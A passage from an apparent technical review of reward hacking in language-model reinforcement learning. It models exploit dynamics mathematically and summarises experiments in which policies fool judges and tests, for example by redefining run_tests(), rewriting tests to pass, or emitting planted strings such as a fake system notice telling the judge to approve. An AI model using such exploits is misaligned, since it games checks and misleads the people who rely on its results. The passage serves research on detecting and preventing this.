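One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that most people use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, which reveals little about the hidden labels. Their algorithm, the Ladder, enforces this by publishing a new score only if it is clearly better than the competitor's last one, and its worst-case error then grows with a power of $\log k$ instead of with $\sqrt{k}$. The vote works by combining hundreds of score differences that such a check would ignore because each is too small to mean anything. Researchers also submit models fitted to real photographs, and these models have much less freedom than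 random lists to match the accidents of one test set.

So adaptive use of an evaluator does not have to lead to exploitation. The harm depends on what the user does with the scores, and reinforcement learning uses them more like the vote does than like the ImageNet researchers did.

### From scores to a gradient

The training loop needs to know how to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected score. Leaving out the prompt, that score is

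$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\tilde r(y).$$

The parameters affect the probability of each output but not the score the evaluator gives it, so the gradient is $\sum_y \tilde r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)$. No computer can add this up over every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

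$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\tilde r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

This formula is the *policy gradient*, and the simplest algorithm based on it is REINFORCE. The algorithm samples some outputs, gets a score for each, and adjusts the parameters to make each sampled output more probable in proportion to its score.

In practice, the algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$, usually an average score, from $\tilde r(y)$. The probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is zero and the baseline does not change the expected gradient. The baseline reduces noise and makes the update easier to interpret, because outputs that score above it become more probable and those that score below it become less probable.

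The evaluator appears in the formula only as the number $\tilde r(y)$. A policy-gradient method differentiates through the policy, whose inner workings the developer can access, and never through the evaluator, so the evaluator can be a test suite, a judge behind an interface or a person. Unlike DRaFT, the method can only compare outputs that the policy has produced.

Applying the formula to the leaderboard shows how close the two methods are. Suppose the policy decides each of the 10,000 labels by a separate coin flip, with one parameter per label setting the coin's bias, and all the coins start fair. For a given photograph, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is then $+\tfrac12$ if the sampled list has a yes there and $-\tfrac12$ if it has a no. The update multiplies each list's values by its score minus the average score, then adds up the results over all the lists. This is again a vote, except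 that lists with unusually high or low scores count for more. If the attacker makes one such update from the same 400 random lists and then picks the label each coin now favours, the result scores about 58 per cent, slightly more than the plain majority. A policy with no skill and no information about the photographs can therefore exploit the leaderboard after a single step of ordinary reinforcement learning.

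A leaderboard of random labels is an extreme case, because there is nothing real to learn and every gain in score comes from the flaw. When good outputs are available, the same update makes them more probable along with the outputs that exploit the flaw. How much more probable each kind becomes depends on how the algorithm weights the two.

### What a lone success is worth

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as this cycle plus a step that normalises the scores within each group. To get the normalised score, called the *advantage*, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from the score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

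Let the evaluator accept a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. The average is $q$, and an accepted answer is $1-q$ above it. The standard deviation, calculated in the usual way for a sample, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. Dividing gives the advantage of an accepted answer, in the form that Lyu and colleagues state it:

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about 2.5, and each of the other seven gets about −0.35. If six pass, each of them gets only about 0.5. An accepted answer therefore has more than four times as much weight in the policy update when it is the only success in its group as when it is one of six.

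This rule makes sense when acceptance means success, because a solution to a hard problem is more informative than another solution to an easy one. But it favours a rare exploit just as much. On a prompt that the policy can rarely solve, an answer that fools the evaluator is likely to be one of very few in its group to earn any reward. Lyu and colleagues measured this in the first ten steps of their runs with easily fooled judges. The judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of answers on hard prompts, which gave an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy prompts they accepted 61 to 67 per cent, which gave an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8.

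A large advantage when accepted is not enough for a kind of answer to spread, because the policy also produces it on occasions when the evaluator rejects it. If the evaluator accepts that kind with probability $f$ and the policy's answers in general with probability $q$, its average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

This is positive only if $f$ is greater than $q$, so an exploit becomes more likely only when the evaluator accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs.

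### An exploit in competition with honest attempts

A small model shows what this comparison does over time. Suppose that the policy has only two strategies, an honest attempt and an exploit, and let $p$ be the probability that it uses the exploit. The evaluator gives the exploit an average reward of $r_E$ and the honest attempt $r_H$. Assume that the log-odds of the exploit change at a rate equal to the difference:

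$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=r_E-r_H.$$

The odds then grow or shrink exponentially, as $e^{(r_E-r_H)t}$, where the unit of time $t$ is arbitrary. Biologists use the same equation, the *replicator equation*, for two types of organism that reproduce at different rates.

On hard prompts, let honest attempts earn 0.2 and the exploit 0.9, and let the exploit start at 1 per cent. If the evaluator's verdicts on honest attempts are right and every exploit is wrong, training goes like this:

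| Time | Share of exploits | Average reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 | 19.8% |
| 3.4 | 10% | 0.27 | 18% |
| 6.6 | 50% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 9.7 | 90% | 0.83 | 2% |
| 13.1 | 99% | 0.89 | 0.2% |

The reward rises modestly for the first quarter of this period, then steeply while the policy loses its ability to do the task.

If honest attempts instead earn 0.95, with the evaluator and the exploit unchanged, the exploit earns 0.05 less than they do, and its odds halve about every 14 units of time. After 13.1 units its share falls to about 0.5 per cent. The evaluator still wrongly accepts the exploit nine times out of ten, but the flaw does no lasting harm because honest attempts earn more.

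The starting share also matters. Rad and colleagues point out that a strategy that starts at exactly zero stays there, since the policy never samples it. One that starts at one in a million would need about 20 units of time to reach half, only three times as long as one that starts at 1 per cent. The equation understates how long rare exploits take to find, because it assumes the policy samples every strategy continuously, in proportion to its probability. A real run with 256 answers per step would produce a one-in-a-million exploit only about once in 3,900 steps. Rad and colleagues also derive the equation for a *softmax* policy, which turns adjustable scores into probabilities, as language models do when they choose each word. The rate of change of the log-odds then has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, so the shares of rare strategies change much more slowly, though the same strategy still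 wins. An exploit that climbs from 1 to 50 per cent spends nearly nine-tenths of that time below 10 per cent.

A more serious simplification is that honest attempts keep earning 0.2, although training is supposed to improve them. If the policy can instead learn to favour the right answers among its honest attempts, those answers become a separate strategy with a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0 and the exploit still earns 0.9. Under the same equation, the exploit rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, because most other attempts earn less at first. Then the right answers take over and the exploit fades away.

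Rad and colleagues reach this more hopeful conclusion for the general case. In their equations, right answers eventually displace wrong ones if the evaluator is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and the evaluator's errors only slow this down. If it is more likely to accept a wrong answer, training drives accuracy to zero. They tested these predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the rewards. Its accuracy on separate problems rose or fell as the equations predicted.

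Natural errors also fit the prediction, at least when the tests are reasonably good. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training against weak test suites that still favoured correct programs. The share of wrong programs that passed stayed level in two of the three families it examined and drifted down in the third. But close to half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to real bugs, and these were concentrated on certain tasks, so an average over all tasks can look harmless even when particular tasks go wrong.

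The average acceptance rate for wrong answers can also mislead, because it changes with the policy, as the tests' accuracy did in the list task. In the example with hard prompts, the evaluator accepts about 1 per cent of wrong answers at the start, but nearly 90 per cent once the policy mostly uses the exploit.

Which of the two versions of the model applies depends on whether the policy can learn to answer correctly. If it can pick out the attempts that will succeed, the exploit has to compete with correct answers, which usually earn at least as much reward. If the problems are too hard for it to do that, the exploit competes with the average attempt and easily earns more. Lyu and colleagues' experiments on which loophole a policy finds first support this, since exploitation became established only on hard prompts.

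### When reward rises and correctness falls

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimize at all. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that $\pi'$ is better by the proxy and worse by the true reward:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

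In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms earns more than a set the owner would prefer.

But a reversal appears as soon as the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and bedroom 60 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. It earns 1.2 on average by the proxy and is worth 1.2 to the owner. Another policy always cleans the attic and kitchen, which earns 1 and is worth 2. The proxy ranks the first policy higher even though it is worth less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are nearly unavoidable. Over the set of all policies that may act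 at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

Language models are policies of this kind, so almost every evaluator they train against is hackable in this sense. But the result shows only that a bad pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path training takes, and a run may never move from the better policy to the worse one.

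Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put the path back in. Their verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They follow the policy as it moves continuously along the exact gradient of the reward, which removes the noise of sampling. Two quantities describe the state of training. Write $a$ for the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and $h$ for the *hacked share*, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then $c=a(1-h)$. With dots for rates of change,

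$$\dot c=(1-h)\,\dot a-a\,\dot h.$$

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. The second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are hacks. Correctness falls exactly when

$$a\,\dot h>(1-h)\,\dot a,$$

and Moya and colleagues prove that training passes from a better policy to a worse one with a higher reward if and only if this holds at some moment. They need no separate condition for the reward. Along the exact gradient, the reward never falls, and it can only stand still if the policy does too.

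Suppose the verifier accepts 60 per cent of answers and 30 per cent of these are hacks, so 42 per cent of all answers are correct. Further training then raises acceptance by 2 percentage points and the hacked share by 3. The higher acceptance adds about $0.7\times 2=1.4$ points to correctness and the higher hacked share removes about $0.6\times 3=1.8$, so correctness falls slightly while the reward rises. If the hacked share had risen by only 2 points, correctness would have improved a little. A growing hacked share is therefore a warning sign, but not yet reward hacking.

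What makes the hacked share grow is less obvious, because this verifier gives hacks and correct answers the same reward. In the two-strategy model, equal rewards would leave the odds between them unchanged. A policy that learns by gradient behaves differently. Take one prompt with three possible answers, one correct, one a hack and one that the verifier rejects, and give each its own adjustable score in a softmax. Moya and colleagues calculate that the log-odds of the hack against the correct answer then change at the rate

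$$(1-a)(p_H-p_G),$$

where $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of the hack and the correct answer. Whichever is more common pulls further ahead, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern among equally good answers, where the one that starts with the highest probability ends up displacing the rest.

In a neural network the answers also share parameters, so reinforcing one changes the probability of others. Moya and colleagues capture this with a vector for each group of answers. For a group $S$, the vector $v_S$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, and it points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. With $G$ for correct answers, $H$ for hacks and $N$ for rejected ones, the log-odds of hacks against correct answers change at the rate

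$$a(1-a)\left[h\,|v_H-v_G|^2+(v_H-v_G)\cdot(v_G-v_N)\right].$$

The hacked share grows if and only if the sum in the brackets is positive.

The first term in the brackets, *hack bias*, comes from the hacks that the verifier has already accepted. They contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, and their contribution favours more hacks like them. This term is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share if the vectors stay the same.

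The second term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, comes from learning to produce correct answers. It is positive if the change that turns rejected answers into correct ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, correct patches might tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and incorrect patches that pass the tests might be shorter still. Training that makes patches shorter would then raise correctness at first, and the hacked share along with it. If hacks were longer than correct patches, the leakage would be negative and counteract the hack bias.

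Moya and colleagues tested the formula on a small artificial problem, a *contextual bandit*, in which a policy sees a prompt and chooses one answer. The problem had eight prompts, each with 16 correct answers, 16 hacks and 16 answers that the verifier rejects. They could compute every gradient exactly and choose the starting shares and the leakage. In every run, the verifier accepted two-thirds of the answers at the start.

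| Hacked share at the start | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness as the reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |
| 30% | 1.2 | +1 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 | Rose |

The first three runs differ only in their starting share. With a leakage of −1, the sum changes sign at a hacked share of 25 per cent. The run that began below this level improved, and the two that began above it went wrong. In the run that began at 30 per cent, the hacked share grew from the beginning, but acceptance rose fast enough that correctness still improved for a while. A developer who checked correctness during that time would not have noticed the problem.

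The last two runs start with the same proportions of correct, hacked and rejected answers as the second run. They differ from it only in the features of the *rejected* answers, which determine which direction leads away from failure. This difference was enough to make the decline happen earlier or to prevent it within the period shown. The starting share of hacks therefore cannot predict the outcome by itself, and neither can the share of hacks that the verifier accepts, which was 100 per cent in every run.

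The formula is exact only for a fixed verifier and infinitely small steps without sampling noise, and it describes a single moment. The vectors change as the policy learns, so a sum that is positive now may turn negative later. Moya and colleagues therefore also trained a half-billion-parameter language model with ordinary GRPO. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong earlier, so copying it was a hack. Before this training, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent hacks and 40 per cent rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Training with additional correctness labels avoided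 this decline in correct answers.

The two kinds of answer were equally common in the fine-tuning data and earned the same reward, so neither frequency nor reward explains why training favoured the hacks. Copying a hint is probably easier to learn than applying the rules to every digit, and if so, the updates that raised acceptance fastest would have favoured copying. The experiment made hacks common from the start, so it shows how quickly training can amplify them but not how often an ordinary model starts with so many.

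## Which flaws does a language model find during reinforcement learning?

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the evaluator accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine these two conditions in one number that a developer can calculate before training starts. A pattern's *propensity* is the share of the starting policy's answers that show it. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of these wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, the pattern's *exposure* is

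$$N\times\text{propensity}\times\text{false-positive rate},$$

which is how many times per step the exploit earns a reward at the beginning. Take a policy that writes 256 answers per step, of which 2 per cent contain no mathematics and just assert that they are right. If the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, the exposure is about 3. If only one answer in a thousand is like this, the exposure is about 0.15, and a judge that accepted every one of them would raise it no higher than 0.26.

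Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, and that exposure would predict which pattern came first better than either propensity or the false-positive rate alone.

### Fourteen planted exploits

Lyu and colleagues used seven language models as evaluators to judge whether a maths answer matches the reference. They took 14 patterns, none involving any mathematics, that earlier studies had used to fool such judges. The patterns include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", a thousand random characters, the single word "True" and a fake system notice ordering the judge to approve. They submitted an example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often each judge accepted it. The judges differed widely. xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of the problems. The far larger Qwen3.6-35B accepted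 the lone "{" on 85 per cent but rarely accepted any other pattern.

The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which almost never writes such answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to write them in a short round of supervised training. They made three versions of the starting policy, each trained on 2,000 examples. Each pattern made up 0.3 per cent of the examples for one version, 1.2 per cent for another and 4 per cent for the third, and the remaining examples were the model's own correct answers. A judge's false-positive rates were the same across the three versions, but the policy's propensity to write each pattern changed, so the experiment could separate the effects of the two.

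They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward:

- 24 runs combined four judges, two sets of problems (easy and hard) and the three starting policies.
- 9 runs used the other three judges on the hard problems.
- 3 runs used the most easily fooled judge on the hard problems, with a starting policy that had nothing planted in it.

A separate checker, not used for reward, determined which answers were correct. Exploitation counted as having begun when the rate of accepted wrong answers of one pattern was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive measurements.

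In all 12 runs where this happened, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in only 2, and in 5 runs it had neither.

The false-positive rate is better at predicting whether a pattern spreads at all. In the 24 runs with the main judges, it scored 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while exposure scored 0.974. A developer who knows what a judge accepts therefore already has a fair idea of which patterns might spread. Propensity mainly helps to predict which exploit comes first.

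The 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs each had its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose three pairs of patterns for which exposure predicted one pattern and one of exposure's factors predicted the other. They ran each pair twice, and the table shows the first run of each.

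| Judge | Planted answer | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Spread from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
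| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure spread first. The claim about theorems appears in two of the pairs, with the same judge and false-positive rate in both. It took over in the run where the policy wrote it 1.4 per cent of the time, but never spread in the run where that figure was 0.6 per cent.

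Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. In the main runs, the starting step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted line puts it near step 138 for an exposure of 2, step 67 for an exposure of 4 and step 33 for an exposure of 8. A plausible reason is that a pattern needs a few hundred rewards before it spreads, so doubling the rate of rewards halves the time needed to collect them. The patterns that spread had collected between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation began. No pattern in the main runs spread from an exposure below 1.92. In the six later runs, exploitation began at about two-thirds of the predicted step, which was still within the margin of error that Lyu and colleagues had recorded beforehand.

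All of this holds only for hard problems. On easy ones, where an accepted exploit has a much smaller advantage, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread. Of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problems, 7 showed exploitation only on the hard problems, and none showed it only on the easy ones. The two sets of problems also came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

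### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, which training soon changes. In the run with the lone bracket, "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps later and had replaced the bracket by step 300. Lyu and colleagues saw a second pattern spread in six runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first pattern.

The comparison with the group's average explains this. At the start, the judge in that run accepted about a fifth of all answers, so a bracket, which it accepted 69 per cent of the time, scored far above the average. Once brackets filled most of each group, the average approached 69 per cent, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could gain. "Thought process:" had a rate of 86 per cent. The policy must also still be producing the better pattern by then. In the first run in the table, the claim about theorems had a higher acceptance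 rate than the first exploit, but it had disappeared from the policy's answers, so the policy kept using the first exploit.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a flaw. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which pattern spread first, because the policy had been exploiting a different one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had spread first in the original run. Another pattern took its place, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

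Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would spread first in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth run, exposure pointed to the fake system notice, which did not spread. The judge accepted the notice 30 per cent of the time, but it accepted 26 per cent of the policy's answers overall, so the notice earned hardly more reward than an average answer.

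### The policy with nothing planted

Before planting any of the 14 patterns in the model, Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 of its answers and found 19 that matched any of them. Even if a judge accepted all 19, their combined exposure would be less than 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that spread first. In a run against a judge that a policy had exploited in other researchers' work, the unplanted model produced 5 such answers among 76,800 and exploited nothing in 300 steps. The three control runs against the most easily fooled judge also ended without exploitation. Extending the fitted line down to an exposure of 0.03 puts the start of the spread beyond step 10,000, which is far outside the data but suggests how unlikely this policy was to find these flaws.

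So the experiments show which exploit a model finds first when it can find several. But the evidence is that an ordinary small model finds none of these patterns in a run of normal length. The monitor recognised only the 14 known patterns, and a larger policy might find others.

Some models find a loophole without any planting. In one clear case, the environment used medium and hard LeetCode problems, which are programming puzzles. It checked each program by calling a function named `run_tests()`, but the program could define its own function of that name and so replace the real tests. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not this possibility. Before training, the model Qwen3-4B attempted the trick in 0.09 per cent of its answers, or about once every four steps of 256 answers. In every run that left the loophole open, the trick became the dominant behaviour after roughly 80 to 100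 steps. The trained model then cheated successfully on 79 per cent of the test problems. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, some checked only a couple of cases with hard-coded answers, and some contained wrong tests written to fit the program's own mistakes.

Exposure in the LeetCode runs was at most about 0.23, far below the 1.92 that the judge experiments seemed to require, and the line fitted to those experiments would have put the takeover after step 1,000. The LeetCode runs used a larger model, a different task and a much higher learning rate. The threshold and timing from the judge experiments therefore can't serve as general rules.

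Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, report an exploit that nobody had anticipated. Their benchmark tests agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools, in a simulated smartphone. In its search tasks, a language model grades only the agent's final message to the user, judging whether its content is right. When they used this evaluator as a training reward, the agent learned to write long strings of template code, full of nested conditions, instead of an answer. The judge accepted one message that introduced the user's most common contact but never named anyone. Adding a task-independent check on message style stopped the exploit.

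The agent's code strings grew more complex during training, so the policy probably reached the final strings through simpler ones that also earned rewards. Anyone auditing the starting policy would have had to recognise the simpler strings as dangerous.

Judges that check maths answers have also failed when no one had planted a flaw in them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, describes a run in which 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study it covers, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five used the same kind of judge and did not collapse, so chance can decide whether a policy finds a rare exploit early enough.

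### Exploits left over from earlier training

Developers rarely plant exploits on purpose, but they can do it by accident. Before reinforcement learning, many train a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, and those solutions may include cheats. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how much these cheats matter, using an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the tests, and it can change both. The proxy reward is whether the tests pass, and the true reward is whether the model solved the original puzzle, which a short program can check exactly.

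Eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, and two of them learned to cheat. The other six first trained on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues had kept only solutions that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, but this filter cannot remove successful cheats, which made up 1.2 per cent of the remaining examples.

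After this training the models almost never cheated, but during reinforcement learning two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached peaks of 80 to 90 per cent cheating while their true reward collapsed. The other four cheated in fewer than 20 per cent of cases or hardly at all. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, although it is about the same size as the two whose true reward collapsed. Contamination at this level made exploitation more likely but not certain.

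A larger share of cheats in the training examples had a stronger effect. Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. All three models began cheating later with 5 per cent than with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80 per cent of the time whatever the share. Qwen2.5-3B cheated 19 per cent of the time with the smallest share and about 50 per cent with the larger ones.

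The examples also seem to determine which flaw a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, rewrote the tests so that they always passed. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the tests untouched and changed the target number to one it could reach. These are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason they cheated differently, but the difference fits the role of propensity in the experiments with judges.

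Text that only describes cheating can have a similar effect. In preliminary work at Anthropic, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training a Claude model on invented documents which say that Claude often exploits its reward, without showing how. On simple programming tasks, the share of answers in which the model tried to replace the test function rose from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent. Realistic further training to make the model a helpful assistant reduced the attempts to zero or nearly zero. The increase is tiny, but Qwen3-4B's rate of cheating also started at 0.09 per cent before cheating took over in its LeetCode environment.

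Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute carried such an experiment through to reinforcement learning in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used open models to rebuild a 2025 Anthropic study that had used the company's own training environments. About 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts explained three ways to fool the tests in a coding environment. The models then trained in that environment with prompts that did not mention the tricks. Both Olmo models learned to use the tricks in both attempts, but neither of the two GPT-OSS models did.

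All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. The GPT-OSS models could therefore use the tricks but did not discover them from the documents alone. Before reinforcement learning, the documents had barely made any model cheat more often unless the prompt encouraged cheating. The Olmo models learned to cheat anyway, so a test on a limited number of answers can miss a propensity high enough to matter over a whole training run.

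### Why random errors do less damage

Every exploit so far depends on an error that the evaluator makes repeatedly on the same kind of answer. Suppose instead that it errs at random. It accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever else the answer contains. If $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

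$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant $\rho^+$ cancels. If both error rates are 20 per cent, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning without reversing it, as Rad and colleagues' equations predict. Every kind of wrong answer earns the same 0.2 on average, so the policy gains nothing by switching between them. A *systematic* error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a word or a format, which the policy can learn to produce.

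The studies that Gupta and Joshi review are mostly consistent with this. In one, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40 per cent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 per cent on a maths test, compared with 76 without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent. In another study, reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3 to 5 points. Random errors also lower the final result when training stops early or includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

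Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic evaluator errors on one task, adding and subtracting several decimal numbers. With a correct evaluator, the models improved from about 20 per cent right to about 90. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy. A systematic tendency to reject right answers also caused only a delay. In an extreme version, the evaluator rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, while the Olmo model inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector, and both then learned the arithmetic.

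Accuracy suffered lasting damage when the evaluator systematically accepted wrong answers. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its replies with that word but still calculated mostly correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64 per cent. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1 per cent, because the model replaced its usual solution with Python code, which it could not run, and made up the output. The effect of a trigger word therefore depends on the behaviour that comes with it. When the error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because using the word brought too little reward.

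An evaluator's error rate at the start of training can also be misleading. Egashira and colleagues had an evaluator accept answers slightly above or below the right one. The models stopped improving at about step 50, once nearly all their answers fell within this margin. The researchers then halved the margin by accepting errors on only one side. This evaluator wrongly accepted fewer answers at first, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward steadily pushed them towards errors on that side.

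Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an evaluator's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. The evidence is strongest for maths tasks and Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Comparing the reward with a stronger reference

In ordinary training, nobody knows how much of a rising reward reflects real improvement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this for open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies used the same rubrics to grade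 answers to 300 test questions, and these grades did not affect the training.

The researchers checked the criteria that the training evaluator had newly credited since the last check, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not rise and stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. In medicine with the weak evaluator, two larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the original 7-billion-parameter policy.

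Part of this increase could come from the policy running out of real improvements, which would make the evaluator's ordinary mistakes a larger share of the new credits. But the weak evaluator's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, and a fixed set of mistakes would not produce that. The policy's score on an outside medical benchmark was consistent with this, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450.

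These policies exploited quite ordinary flaws, producing more and more of the answers that graders tend to overrate anyway. In about a third of the cases where an evaluator wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things. In another third, the evaluator credited the answer with something it did not contain, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a loosely matching topic. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both evaluators, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors.

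Even a strong evaluator did not make up for what the rubrics left out. With GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator during training, judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained policy's. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less concise and less accurate.

A panel of models can be wrong too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model must explain a decision by citing the features that led to it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can work out which features mattered. The true reward is high if the model cites those features and no others.

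They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with various flawed versions of this reward, and also scored every output with the exact version. One flawed version checked only that the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pass this check by citing nearly every feature. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features when three would have been enough. By the end, the flawed reward was 0.94, but the exact reward had dropped from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward instead raised it to 0.84 in one run and 0.91 in another.

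Random errors did comparable damage in this experiment. When the evaluator misread each feature with a probability of 15 per cent, the true reward ended at 0.68. At that rate, with ten features, about 80 per cent of outputs contain at least one misreading. At 5 per cent, the true reward reached 0.82, nearly as high as with the exact version. Unlike with the padded explanations, the noisy reward fell along with the true reward, so a developer watching it would have seen that something was wrong.

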